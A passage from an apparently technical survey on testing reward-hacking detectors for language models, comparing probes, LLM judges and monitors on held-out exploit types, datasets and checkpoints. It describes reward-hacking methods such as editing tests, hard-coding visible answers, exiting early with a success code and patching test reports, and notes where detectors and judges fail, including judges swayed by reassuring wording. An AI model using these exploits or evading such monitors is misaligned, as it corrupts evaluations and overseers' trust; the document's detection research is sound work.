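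Pooling can also make a good detector look worse than it is. If a detector ranks every hack above every honest example within each dataset, but scores honest work in one dataset higher than hacks in another, the pooled AUROC falls below 1. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) therefore reports the comparisons between groups separately. Pooling is also a problem in a leave-one-mode-out test because each rotation trains a new detector, and different detectors' scores may not be on the same scale.

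When Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to judge the attempts, its AUROC was 0.922 on the pooled data but 0.785 when they compared only attempts at the same problem. Their classifier based on edits to the test file averaged 0.816 over all problems, but it scored 0.988 where the file was editable and 0.5 where it was locked. Each exploit type needs its own result because an average can hide where a detector fails.

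### Withholding a type, a dataset, a task or a model

Papers use "held out" for several different tests:

| Withheld from training | New at test time | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The problems to be solved | Exploit types, source and model |
| An exploit type | The way of cheating | Source, format, model and labelling procedure |
| A dataset | Tasks, format, length and labelling, all at once | Exploit types |
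| A model | The habits of the model that wrote the work | Tasks and exploit types |

Withholding a dataset is closer to what happens when a developer uses a detector somewhere new, but a drop in the score is hard to interpret because many things change at once. The training data may also still include the exploit type, through another dataset. Fomin's benchmark has two datasets of plainly harmful requests, and the probe's accuracy on them was 71.1% when only the tested dataset was withheld and 44.6% when both were.

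Withholding one agent model's sessions from training is a different test from withholding an exploit type, because a detector could recognize every exploit type in one model's work and still fail on a model that writes differently. Belenky and colleagues trained and tested their encoder on sessions from three agent models, and they list its performance on other models as untested.

### A one-word detector that passes

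The following example is constructed. Suppose the word "expected" occurs in 90% of hacks and 10% of honest solutions, and a detector gives a score of 1 to any solution containing the word and 0 to any other. If the word occurs in a share p of hacks and q of honest solutions, then counting ties as half gives

AUROC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

| Test hacks | Hacks with the word | Honest solutions with the word | AUROC |
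|---|---|---|---|
| Types seen in training | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| A new type that shares the word | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| A new type that rarely uses it | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |

A detector that checks for one word does exactly as well on a new exploit type that shares the word as on the types it trained on. A researcher who saw only this result could mistake it for a detector that had learned a general concept of reward hacking. Passing the test therefore rules out a detector that depends on features found only in the training types, but not one that depends on a cue common to all types.

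The prompt excerpt that asked for hacks in *Terminal Wrench* is such a cue. A detector that recognized only this excerpt would score perfectly on every withheld category of the original hacks.

Kale and Vishwanath found the same problem in tests of prompt-injection probes. They built a classifier from seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without using the model's activations or the content of the texts. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in the applications it trained on and still 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, because in all of them injections arrive at predictable moments and usually add text. When the classifier had to distinguish conversations with an injection from the same conversations without it, its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

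### What a failure can mean

The AUROC of 0.50 in the last row of the table comes from a detector that responds to only one word. But a detector that had correctly learned several exploit types could get the same score on a new type that differed from them in substance.

An AUROC well below 0.5 is more informative because the detector must be using some feature that is more strongly associated with honest solutions than with the new hacks, and the researcher can look for that feature. For example, if "expected" occurred in 10% of the new hacks but in 50% of the honest solutions to the same tasks, the one-word detector would have an AUROC of 0.30.

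On new exploit types, a detector sometimes still ranks hacks above honest work even though all its scores have shifted. Kale and Vishwanath trained a probe with extra harmless examples and tested it in new applications on attacks written as plain text. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged only 58% of the attacks, against 95% for the standard probe. Yet it ranked the attacks above the same conversations without them more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. Both measures matter, because readers could not see the better ranking from the threshold result alone, and a developer who could not reset the threshold would still miss many of the attacks.

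A detector might also fail on a withheld category because it had too little training data. Withholding the largest category in *Terminal Wrench* leaves fewer than 1,400 hacks to train on. A fair comparison would train another detector after deleting the same number of hacks at random instead. If that detector does just as badly on the category, the shortage of data is enough to explain the failure. If the reference detector trained on all categories also does badly, the category may be hard to detect or poorly labelled.

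The test is unreliable for small categories. The smallest category that Bercovich and colleagues list has 38 sessions. If a detector caught 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 93%, assuming the sessions were independent. Sessions on the same task usually aren't independent, which makes the interval wider, so Jiang and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling whole problems rather than single attempts.

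### How finely to divide the types

If exploit types are defined too narrowly, a type very similar to the withheld one stays in the training data. A lookup table and a chain of if-statements that print the same answers could count as two types, but a detector trained on one has practically seen the other. Hard-coding and special-casing raise the same concern, since both put the visible answers into the solution. If the types are too broad, the training data may have little in common with the test data. For example, a detector trained only on flattery has had little chance to learn to recognize tampering with a test file.

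It is better to test a detector both on single exploits and on whole categories it never saw. In *MechAudit-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) sort 40 attacks on language models into eight categories of five. They first withhold a single attack, then a whole category, which also removes the attacks most similar to it. They fixed the categories before examining any activations, so they could not draw the boundaries to suit the results. The taxonomy of Quan and colleagues would allow similar tests for reward hacking. For example, its category "evaluation gaming" includes hard-coded lookups, modified tests and stolen answer keys.

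A convincing result also needs a simple detector, such as a word counter, tested on the same withheld exploit type. If the word counter catches that type about as well as the probe does, the probe's success is not evidence that it recognizes the concept. If only the probe succeeds, vocabulary is a less likely explanation, but the probe could still be using a cue that word counts miss, such as the order of the steps. Changing the wording while keeping the exploit the same would test for some of these cues directly.

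The probe should also catch several withheld exploit types at a single threshold, set without using those types, and should not flag honest work on the same tasks. Fomin cautions that even then, the result does not cover attackers who adapt to the detector. A model that earns reward by avoiding detection could become such an attacker during training.

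## What happens when an exploit type or a dataset is held out?

Reward hacking detectors perform unevenly on held-out exploit types and datasets. When Jiang and colleagues withheld one exploit type at a time, their probe caught two types almost as well as before but missed many hacks of a third. Withholding whole datasets raises some scores and lowers others.

### Withholding an exploit type

Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B competition programming problems from CodeContests, a public dataset. The model had up to three turns per problem, each limited to 600 tokens, and saw the test results between turns. It tampered with tests only in the condition where the test file was editable, and nearly all the hard-coding and special-casing occurred in the condition where the file was locked.

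GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of the attempts. For each one, it received the problem, the original and final test files, a structural comparison of the two files, the final program, and the results of the visible and hidden tests. It then chose one of eight categories, including the four exploit types introduced earlier. Jiang and colleagues labelled the remaining 36,661 attempts honest by rule, because they had failed the visible tests without changing the test file. As a check, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged about 107,000 attempts from earlier rounds and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 95.9% of cases on whether the attempt used a shortcut.

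The MultiMax probe reads the final turn. For each token i, it joins the activations from layers 18 and 24 into one vector of 8,192 entries, rescales the entries to a common mean and spread (layer normalization, or LN), and computes

u_i = w · LN([h₁₈(i); h₂₄(i)]) + b

MultiMax then averages the eight largest u_i. The training labels apply to whole attempts and do not mark which tokens contain the exploit, so training favors the short passages that best separate hacks from honest attempts, which may be the exploit's code or a comment beside it.

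The table gives the probe's AUROC on each exploit type. Evaluation bypass has no column because the dataset contains only 89 examples.

| Hacks in the training data | Test tampering | Hard-coding | Special-casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.968 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| All except test tampering | 0.764 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| All except hard-coding | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| All except special-casing | 0.972 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
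| Locked condition only | 0.818 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Editable condition only | 0.972 | 0.951 | 0.981 |

When test tampering is left out of the training data, the probe's AUROC on tampering falls from 0.968 to 0.764. Random variation is unlikely to explain the drop, since retraining the full probe with different random seeds barely changed its overall AUROC. The probe still ranks tampering above honest work about three times in four, so some of what it learns from the other types carries over. But simply checking whether the test file changed does better, with an AUROC of 0.920 in the editable condition, where 98% of the hacks are tampering.

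Jiang and colleagues note that every tampering hack edits the test file, compared with 0.3% of hard-coding hacks and 1.6% of special-casing hacks. Tampering can also consist of deleting text. An attempt that empties the test file leaves few tokens to score, whereas a hard-coded answer appears in the solution.

Training on the locked condition alone also removes every tampering example, yet it gives a higher AUROC on tampering, 0.818. The main difference is that this training set has no honest attempts from the editable condition, some of which change the test file harmlessly. If 98% of hacks change the file and the yes-or-no rule scores 0.920, about 14% of honest attempts must also change it. When the training data includes these attempts but no tampering, edits to the test file appear almost only in honest work, so the probe may learn to treat them as a sign of honesty.

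The figures near 0.99 for hard-coding and special-casing are weaker evidence of a general concept than they look. When one of these types is held out, the other stays in the training data, and both put the visible answers into the solution. Most of these solutions also include a comment naming the shortcut, so a probe that had learned only those features would pass both tests.

Training on the editable condition alone is a harder test, because it removes nearly all hard-coding and special-casing hacks at once and leaves mostly tampering. The probe still reaches 0.951 on hard-coding and 0.981 on special-casing. This is the best evidence in the table that different exploits have something in common. However, the editable condition still contains a few hacks of both types, fewer than 200 in total, and a probe can learn a lot from a small number of examples. In another of Jiang and colleagues'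 experiments, 294 hacks were enough for an AUROC of 0.94 on the editable condition.

The result also depends on how the probe combines tokens. Jiang and colleagues trained five probes on the same activations from the editable condition and tested them on the locked one:

| How the probe combines tokens | AUROC on the locked condition |
|---|---|
| MultiMax | 0.959 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.785 |
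| Highest average over 32 consecutive tokens | 0.770 |
| Learned weights for each token (attention) | 0.671 |
| Last token only | 0.592 |

With both conditions in training, all five score at least 0.995. The MultiMax result shows that the activations contain a signal that transfers between tampering and hard-coding, and that some probes miss it. A researcher who had tried only the last-token probe might have concluded that the two have nothing in common inside the model.

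The attention probe did better than MultiMax, however, when Jiang and colleagues applied both, without retraining, to short Python tasks in which the prompt shows one test and hides the others. The attention probe reached 0.917 and MultiMax 0.634. The hacks were hard-coding and special-casing, so the exploit types were familiar but the environment was new. Qwen3-8B read code that a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, had written. The hacks and the honest solutions came from differently trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B, so part of the attention probe's success could come from recognizing which version wrote the code.

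Even within one exploit type, a probe can fail on cases that its training data leave out. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector, using averaged and last-token activations, on 294 hacks from the editable condition that had passed the visible tests, and left failed hacks out of the training data. Its AUROC on all hacks in that condition was 0.51, compared with 0.94 for a detector trained on the same number of hacks chosen regardless of success. Most of the hacks in the evaluation were failed attempts at tampering, an exploit type that the first detector had trained on. That detector had largely learned to detect success, because all its training hacks had passed the visible tests and most honest attempts had failed. It predicted whether an attempt passed those tests with an AUROC of 0.82.

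### Withholding a dataset

Quan and colleagues withheld whole datasets instead. They used six of their benchmark's eleven datasets for this test, and all six contain open-ended answers or agent transcripts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced one of the six, TRACE, a set of 517 conversations between users and coding agents.

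The detector is Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that reads the transcript. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer YES to hacks and NO to honest examples, and computed its score from the probabilities of the two answers:

score = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

In each of six rotations, the model was fine-tuned on five datasets and tested on the sixth, using three random seeds. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. The number after ± is the standard deviation over the seeds.

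| Dataset withheld | Contents | Examples | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Countdown-Code* | Arithmetic puzzles with an editable checker | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 ± 0.001 |
| Jozdien | Code problems and literary questions | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 ± 0.014 |
| Matonski | Computations with an exposed answer file | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 ± 0.009 |
| MALT | Agents on software and research tasks | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 ± 0.038 |
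| TRACE | Coding agents working with a user | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 ± 0.025 |
| *School of Reward Hacks* | Short tasks that state a flawed metric | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 ± 0.055 |
| Average | | 5,021 | 0.859 | 0.895 ± 0.021 |

The average rises by 0.036, but the Jozdien dataset accounts for all of the gain. Without it, the average over the other five datasets falls slightly, from 0.882 to 0.878. The improvement on TRACE is about as large as the variation between seeds.

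Most of these rotations do not withhold an exploit type, because hard-coded answers and other ways of gaming an evaluation appear in several datasets. Two rotations come closer to doing so. In Quan and colleagues' taxonomy, *Countdown-Code* is the only one of the six datasets with reward tampering, and MALT is the only one with deception. The detector improved on each of these datasets without having trained on the category found only there.

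Test tampering is easier to detect in *Countdown-Code* than in Jiang and colleagues' data, so the AUROC of 0.999 on *Countdown-Code* does not necessarily contradict their result. Every hack in *Countdown-Code* removes the same check from the same file, and the untrained model already scored 0.969. The training data also still included TRACE, which has modified tests in its evaluation gaming category. The test edits in Jiang and colleagues' data are varied, and an untrained Qwen3-8B did poorly on them. A hack's category is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to recognize.

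The fall on *School of Reward Hacks*, from 0.869 to 0.729, means that fine-tuning made the model worse at something it could already do. A shortage of data might seem to explain it, because withholding the largest dataset leaves only 2,354 training examples. But Quan and colleagues then trained the same model on practically the same examples by reinforcement learning. The model reasoned about each transcript and gave a probability p that it contained a hack. With y = 1 for a hack and 0 for honest work, the reward was

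1 − (p − y)²

This time the AUROC on *School of Reward Hacks* rose slightly, from 0.862 to 0.879. The change came from one run and was not statistically significant, but there was no large drop. The amount of data therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and how the model learned from the examples probably mattered too.

The structure of the datasets might also have contributed. *School of Reward Hacks* and Jozdien are the only two sources of style gaming, such as padding an answer with words that a metric rewards. Including *School of Reward Hacks* in training helped greatly on Jozdien, but including Jozdien did not help on *School of Reward Hacks*. *School of Reward Hacks* usually pairs a hack with an honest answer to the same prompt, so a detector has to use the answer to tell them apart. Jozdien does not pair its examples this way, so a detector can also learn from differences between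 the prompts, which would not help on paired examples. Quan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Fine-tuning can improve a detector's ranking of transcripts while making its scores less reliable. One measure of reliability is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct label. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.69. Fine-tuning raised the average over the withheld datasets from 0.55 to 1.37. On TRACE it rose from 0.82 to 3.71, which is what a detector would get if it always gave the correct label a probability of about 2%. The detector ranked TRACE transcripts slightly better than before, but it was often confidently wrong. On Matonski, AUROC also rose slightly, while accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 93% to 83%.

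Transfer failed altogether between open-ended answers and multiple choice. The multiple-choice part of the benchmark presents a question and a selected option, and a positive label means that the option earns high reward or displays the behaviour being probed, such as sycophancy. Quan and colleagues trained the detector on each format separately:

| Training data | AUROC on open-ended answers | AUROC on multiple choice |
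|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Open-ended answers | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Multiple choice | 0.492 | 0.999 |

In this experiment, all six open-ended datasets contributed to both training and test data, so the 0.997 measures performance on familiar sources. The fall to 0.445 on multiple choice is clear evidence that the detector does not recognize reward hacking wherever it occurs. The answer format may not be the only cause, because the behaviours also changed. Sycophancy, for example, appears only in the multiple-choice part. The untrained model's 0.587 also suggests that many multiple-choice labels are hard to infer from a general idea of reward hacking.

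### Judges without training on labelled hacks

An LLM judge that has not trained on labelled hacks has no exploit type held out in the usual sense, but its results still show which types a general idea of cheating covers. Quan and colleagues asked six language models to judge the open-ended examples, and the best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had a pooled AUROC of 0.962. The table shows accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 for the five models that judged all six datasets.

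| Judge | Reward tampering | Style gaming | Evaluation gaming | Environment exploitation | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 99.1% | 95.3% | 90.5% | 72.1% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99.7% | 94.7% | 91.7% | 67.4% | 92.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 91.3% | 86.8% | 72.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98.2% | 90.8% | 78.8% | 53.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.8% | 66.2% | 85.6% | 79.1% | 90.4% |

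The difficulty of an exploit type can depend on the judge. Four of the judges did best on reward tampering and worst on environment exploitation, but environment exploitation has at most 43 examples. GPT-5 Nano did worst on reward tampering, partly because it flagged 35% of honest examples overall.

The four stronger judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.878. MALT and TRACE contain long sessions with tools, but they also differ from the other datasets in their tasks, exploit types and labelling, so the comparison cannot establish which of these differences caused the drop.

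Quan and colleagues also varied which parts of each transcript the judges could read. On a fixed set of 800 examples, Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.977 with the full transcript, 0.950 without the model's reasoning and 0.645 with only the reasoning. That judge evidently relied mostly on the model's actions or answers rather than its reasoning. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, removing the reasoning raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849.

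Judges did much worse in Deshpande and colleagues' own experiments on TRACE. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make the exploits subtle, and human engineers checked them. Of the 517 transcripts, 249 are honest. GPT-5.2, the best judge, reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for honest transcripts) of only 45% when it saw one transcript at a time. Calling every transcript honest would score about 33%. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

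When the judges were given ten transcripts together, GPT-5.2's score rose to 63%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 34 percentage points. The judges were also better at naming the exploits when a group contained more honest transcripts. Comparing transcripts apparently helped them recognize ordinary work.

Once a judge had correctly flagged a hack, Deshpande and colleagues scored whether its description matched the true exploit type. Scores ranged from about 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical exploits, such as modified tests and targeted test cases, and from 0 to about 0.4 for exploits that depend on the purpose of the task, such as leaking information, abusing tools or manipulating style. The low scores suggest that the judges had a poorer grasp of why those transcripts were hacks, not that they missed them, since only correctly flagged hacks were scored.

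In a manual review of 34 transcripts per judge, Deshpande and colleagues found that judges often cleared a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the solution. They also trusted agents that admitted a weakness in their code. In both cases, the judges gave more weight to reassuring words in the conversation than to what the code did.

### A later checkpoint of the same model

A detector can also be tested on a later checkpoint, a version of the same model after further training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a monitor before the model had learned to hack. They started with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a coding environment with three known flaws. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any value, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or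 alter the test report. The prompt described all three flaws and told the model not to use them. The original model hacked in 5 of 1,995 responses. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning in this environment, it hacked in about half.

Because the original model produced almost no hacks, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote artificial ones. The set contained 534 solutions that used an exploit, 247 that considered and rejected one, and 254 that never mentioned one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran these texts through the original model and recorded its activations at one layer.

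Their monitor uses Representational Effective Theory (RET), a method that compresses the history of activations into a short vector, or macrostate. At token t, an encoder f turns the activations so far into a macrostate of 128 numbers, z_t = f(h_1, …, h_t). A second network T predicts the next macrostate from the current one. Training minimizes

prediction error of T(z_t) + λ · classification error of σ(z_t,0)

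where z_t,0 is the first of the 128 numbers and λ sets the weight of the labels. The monitor's score for a token is σ(z_t,0). Unlike an ordinary linear probe on one activation, this score can depend on how the text developed up to that point.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then froze the monitor and tested it on 553 responses from the later checkpoint, including 278 hacks. The AUROC was 0.995 for tokens and 0.997 for whole responses. When set to raise an alarm if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7, the monitor caught every hack and also flagged 14 of the 275 other responses. They call this alarm rule exploratory, so the AUROCs are the more reliable result.

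This is strong evidence of transfer to a new checkpoint and from artificial text to the model's own writing. It does not test a new exploit type, because the artificial hacks used the same three exploits. Wilhelm and colleagues' tests on unseen adapters likewise changed the model but kept the same kind of hack. The new checkpoint may also have made detection only slightly harder. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained other monitors on the later checkpoint's activations, its responses, or both, all caught every hack, with similar numbers of false alarms.

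The RET monitor outperformed two linear baselines trained on the same texts and activations, for both tokens and whole responses. One baseline was a logistic regression probe, and the other used the difference between the average activations of hacking and honest tokens. RET had less of an advantage as a penalty during reinforcement learning, where the linear probe suppressed hacking about as well and the resulting models performed similarly on the tasks.

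A further experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu gives indirect evidence about hard-coding, an exploit absent from the monitor's training examples. They used the monitor to steer the later checkpoint, adjusting the checkpoint's activations whenever the monitor's score rose above 0.5. Without steering, an AI judge found code for the three known exploits in 24 of 64 responses. With sufficiently strong steering, the judge found none, but some hard-coded answers remained, including a program that ignored its input and returned prepared strings in the order of the tests.

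The token AUROC of 0.995 doesn't show how well the monitor separates using an exploit from discussing one, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu excluded passages in which the model merely considered a hack. Those are the honest passages most likely to share a hack's vocabulary. The 14 flagged responses without a hack label are better evidence. Some contained real misbehaviour that the labelling rules had missed, including a patch to the test report. In six others, the model raised one of the exploits and then dropped it, but the monitor still flagged the response. The monitor could not learn directly from the 247 artificial texts that rejected an exploit not to flag such cases, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu also left those passages unlabelled in training.

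## Which controls separate the wording from the exploit?

A detector can pass a test on an unseen exploit type just because the new hacks share vocabulary with the old ones. Researchers can test for this by changing the wording while keeping the exploit, or the reverse, and checking whether the detector's score changes with the wording or with the exploit. Other controls change the labels or the classifier.

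| Control | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training on shuffled labels | Success through memorizing examples | Any cue that goes with the true labels |
| A text-only baseline that does badly | Single words or length as the explanation | Cues the baseline can't use, such as the order of steps |
| Deleting telltale words | Dependence on the deleted words | Synonyms and other cues |
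| Testing on examples that lack those words | Dependence on the listed words | Whether the remaining examples are typical |
| Matched pairs | Topic, format and other shared features | Whatever still differs within each pair |
| Paraphrase | Dependence on the original phrasing | The paraphraser's own habits |
| Removing the agent's reasoning | Dependence on what the agent writes about its work | Words in the commands and code |
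| Changing the formatting | Dependence on markers and layout | Everything in the content |

### Shuffled labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects the language model or the probe's own ability to memorize. Their probes tagged words with parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to reproduce those tags. Random tags follow no grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which tag. They defined

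selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate, a selectivity of 4.5 points. It memorized the random tags so well that its accuracy on the real ones provided little evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random task hardly resembles language. The task gives each word a single random tag, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

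Researchers now often shuffle the real labels among the examples instead. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes with shuffled labels stayed within 0.002 of chance on a task about odd and even counts, while the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That inference is too strong for reward hacking, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between hacks and the word "hardcoded". A detector that had learned only that word would look just as selective as one that recognized the exploit.

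Shuffling labels within groups is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

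The same method would work for reward hacking. Suppose the word "expected" occurs in 90 of 100 hacks and 10 of 100 honest solutions. If a researcher shuffles all the labels together, a control detector scores about 0.5. If the researcher shuffles them separately among solutions with and without the word, the word still predicts the label, and a control detector can score 0.90 from the word alone. A real detector that scored 0.90 would then have a selectivity of zero, compared with 0.40 under the full shuffle.

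### A text-only baseline

A text-only baseline can use more than single words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests baselines with four inputs: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone. It compares its probes with the strongest baseline, which used character sequences. This is sensible because a weak baseline makes any detector look good.

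The baseline also needs as much training data as the detector. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) found that a classifier that used word counts to detect toxic messages had an AUROC of 0.84 when trained on 500 labelled examples and 0.90 when trained on about 5,000.

Simple baselines do well on many safety datasets. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, could score a word counter on 14 public datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks and similar problems. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on every one. The simple classifier that nearly matched the probes of Wang and colleagues was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word:

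score = log(P(harmful) / P(harmless)) + Σ log(P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless))

A classifier that sums scores for single words had an accuracy of 0.84 to 1.00 on familiar data, mostly above 0.95, even though it ignores word order.

A strong word-only baseline shows that the words could explain a detector's score. The detector might still reach that score in another way, and checking this requires a test that changes the words.

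### Removing telltale words

If a detector depends on certain words, deleting them should lower its scores for hacks. In code, a researcher can delete comments and rename variables without changing what the program does. Prose is harder to edit this way because a sentence with missing words may resemble nothing in the training data, and the detector could fail for that reason alone. The researcher must also delete the words from honest examples, or the gaps become a cue.

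Lee and Kondor left the texts intact and changed which ones they tested. They dropped every test example containing any of the 50 words that best predicted the label for a word-count classifier. They also built a balanced test set in which positive and negative examples had similar vocabularies. They transferred the probe in the table from another language model without using labels from the new model.

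| Task | Detector | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, without the 50 words | AUROC, similar vocabularies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Word counter | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | Word counter | 0.982 | Undefined | 0.828 |
| Jailbreaking | Probe | 0.934 | Undefined | 0.778 |

The word counter's own weights determined which 50 words were removed, so it was bound to lose more than the probe. The probe's score is more informative. It did not fall on toxicity, so the probe did not need those words there. On the test with similar vocabularies, it fell by 0.10, which suggests the probe used vocabulary to some extent.

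For jailbreaking, every positive example contained at least one of the 50 words, so removing the examples with those words left no positives to detect. Reward hacking data can have nearly the same problem. In Jiang and colleagues' locked-file data, all but a few hacks include a comment naming the shortcut, and those few may be unusual in other ways.

A harder test adds misleading words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 requests whose wording misrepresents which capabilities a model needs to fulfil them. Probes identified the misrepresented property with 79% accuracy, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings. To test for false alarms, researchers can write honest examples that sound suspicious. *Position* (2026) reports that deception probes often flag such examples, including harmless sarcasm and recitation.

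### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, two examples share most of their text but have different labels. A cue that is identical in both can't help a detector tell them apart. It is hard to write many pairs without creating new cues.

Wu and Wei had Claude write about 523,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In the harmful request of one pair, the user asks which home printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes. The harmless request has "stage money" in place of "twenty pound". For each word, a program counted the pairs in which it appeared only in the harmful request and the pairs in which it appeared only in the harmless one. Once one count exceeded the other by 30, the program listed the word for use in later pairs on the side with the lower count. Wu and Wei also rejected harmful requests containing words such as "illegal" or "steal", and harmless ones containing phrases such as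 "without getting caught".

Some wording cues remained in the pairs. When the writing was complete, pairs with "own" only in the harmless request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmful request by 14,815. Further editing reduced this gap to 5,988 pairs, about 1% of the dataset. The median pair differs by seven words, so there could also be subtler patterns.

A detector that looks nearly perfect on ordinary data can fail on matched pairs. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five language models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 on broad test data, but it fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 pairs of requests matched by topic, with one harmful and one harmless request in each pair. With thresholds set on the broad data, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but they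 also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

The same probes scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. Both results are possible because the same threshold applies to every pair. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 0.9 and 0.7 in one pair, and 0.5 and 0.3 in another. Any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless one at 0.7. A study of matched pairs should therefore report false alarms at one threshold as well as the ranking within pairs.

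Training on labelled matched pairs restored the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried it. The activations therefore contained the relevant information, but the probes could fit the broad data without using it.

Existing pairs for reward hacking are usually less closely matched. *U-Space* (2026) uses 100 pairs from *School of Reward Hacks*, each with a hack and an honest response to the same task. The two responses can differ throughout, so *U-Space* also measures how well length alone separates them. Its method compares activations with a direction built from characteristic words. It performs worst on hacks that read like ordinary text, such as plausible fabricated citations and excessive politeness.

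For the second-largest-number task, a closer pair would be two programs that store answers in a table called "cache". One computes each answer before storing it, and the other starts with the two visible answers already in the table. The comments, names and length could be almost identical, so a detector would have to tell the programs apart by what they do.

### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

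The cleaned prompts of Wang and colleagues, such as "How to make a bread", work like one half of a matched pair because they combine the phrasing of harmful prompts with harmless content. The probes flagged most of them until GPT-4o also changed the phrasing.

The probes also missed most harmful requests from unfamiliar sources. After training on one collection of harmful questions, they caught at most 31% of the requests in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench, two other collections, and some probes caught almost none. Unlike the cleaned prompts, these requests differ from the training data in topic as well as phrasing, so this failure is harder to attribute to wording alone.

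Changing the classifier did not help. On one model's activations, a support vector machine (the study's main classifier), logistic regression and a small neural network all reached 99% accuracy on familiar data but only 23% to 30% on cleaned prompts. The likely cause is the training data, which paired harmful requests with general instructions from Alpaca or Dolly, so phrasing and content predicted the same label.

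Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether requests were safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they report these results for the original datasets, where a model that judged requests by their phrasing could also have done well. The cleaned prompts would have been a better test.

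The cleaning was imperfect. The instructions called for harmless words that resembled the harmful ones, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A model might read "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder", which would preserve some of the original meaning. Replacements like this are unlikely to explain a failure on most of the prompts.

### Removing the reasoning from *Terminal Wrench*

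Bercovich and colleagues tested their GPT-5.4 judge on three versions of each hack: the original, the sanitized version without explicit references to hacking, and a stripped version with only commands and their results. Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning from the input to their 14-million-parameter encoder, first only at test time and then in training as well.

| Detector | Transcript | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
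|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Original | 0.968 | 0.82 |
| LLM judge | Sanitized | 0.947 | 0.62 |
| LLM judge | Stripped | 0.917 | 0.44 |
| Encoder | Sanitized, with reasoning | 0.947 | 0.83 |
| Encoder | Reasoning removed at test time | 0.621 | 0.09 |
| Retrained encoder | Reasoning removed in training and testing | 0.763 | 0.23 |

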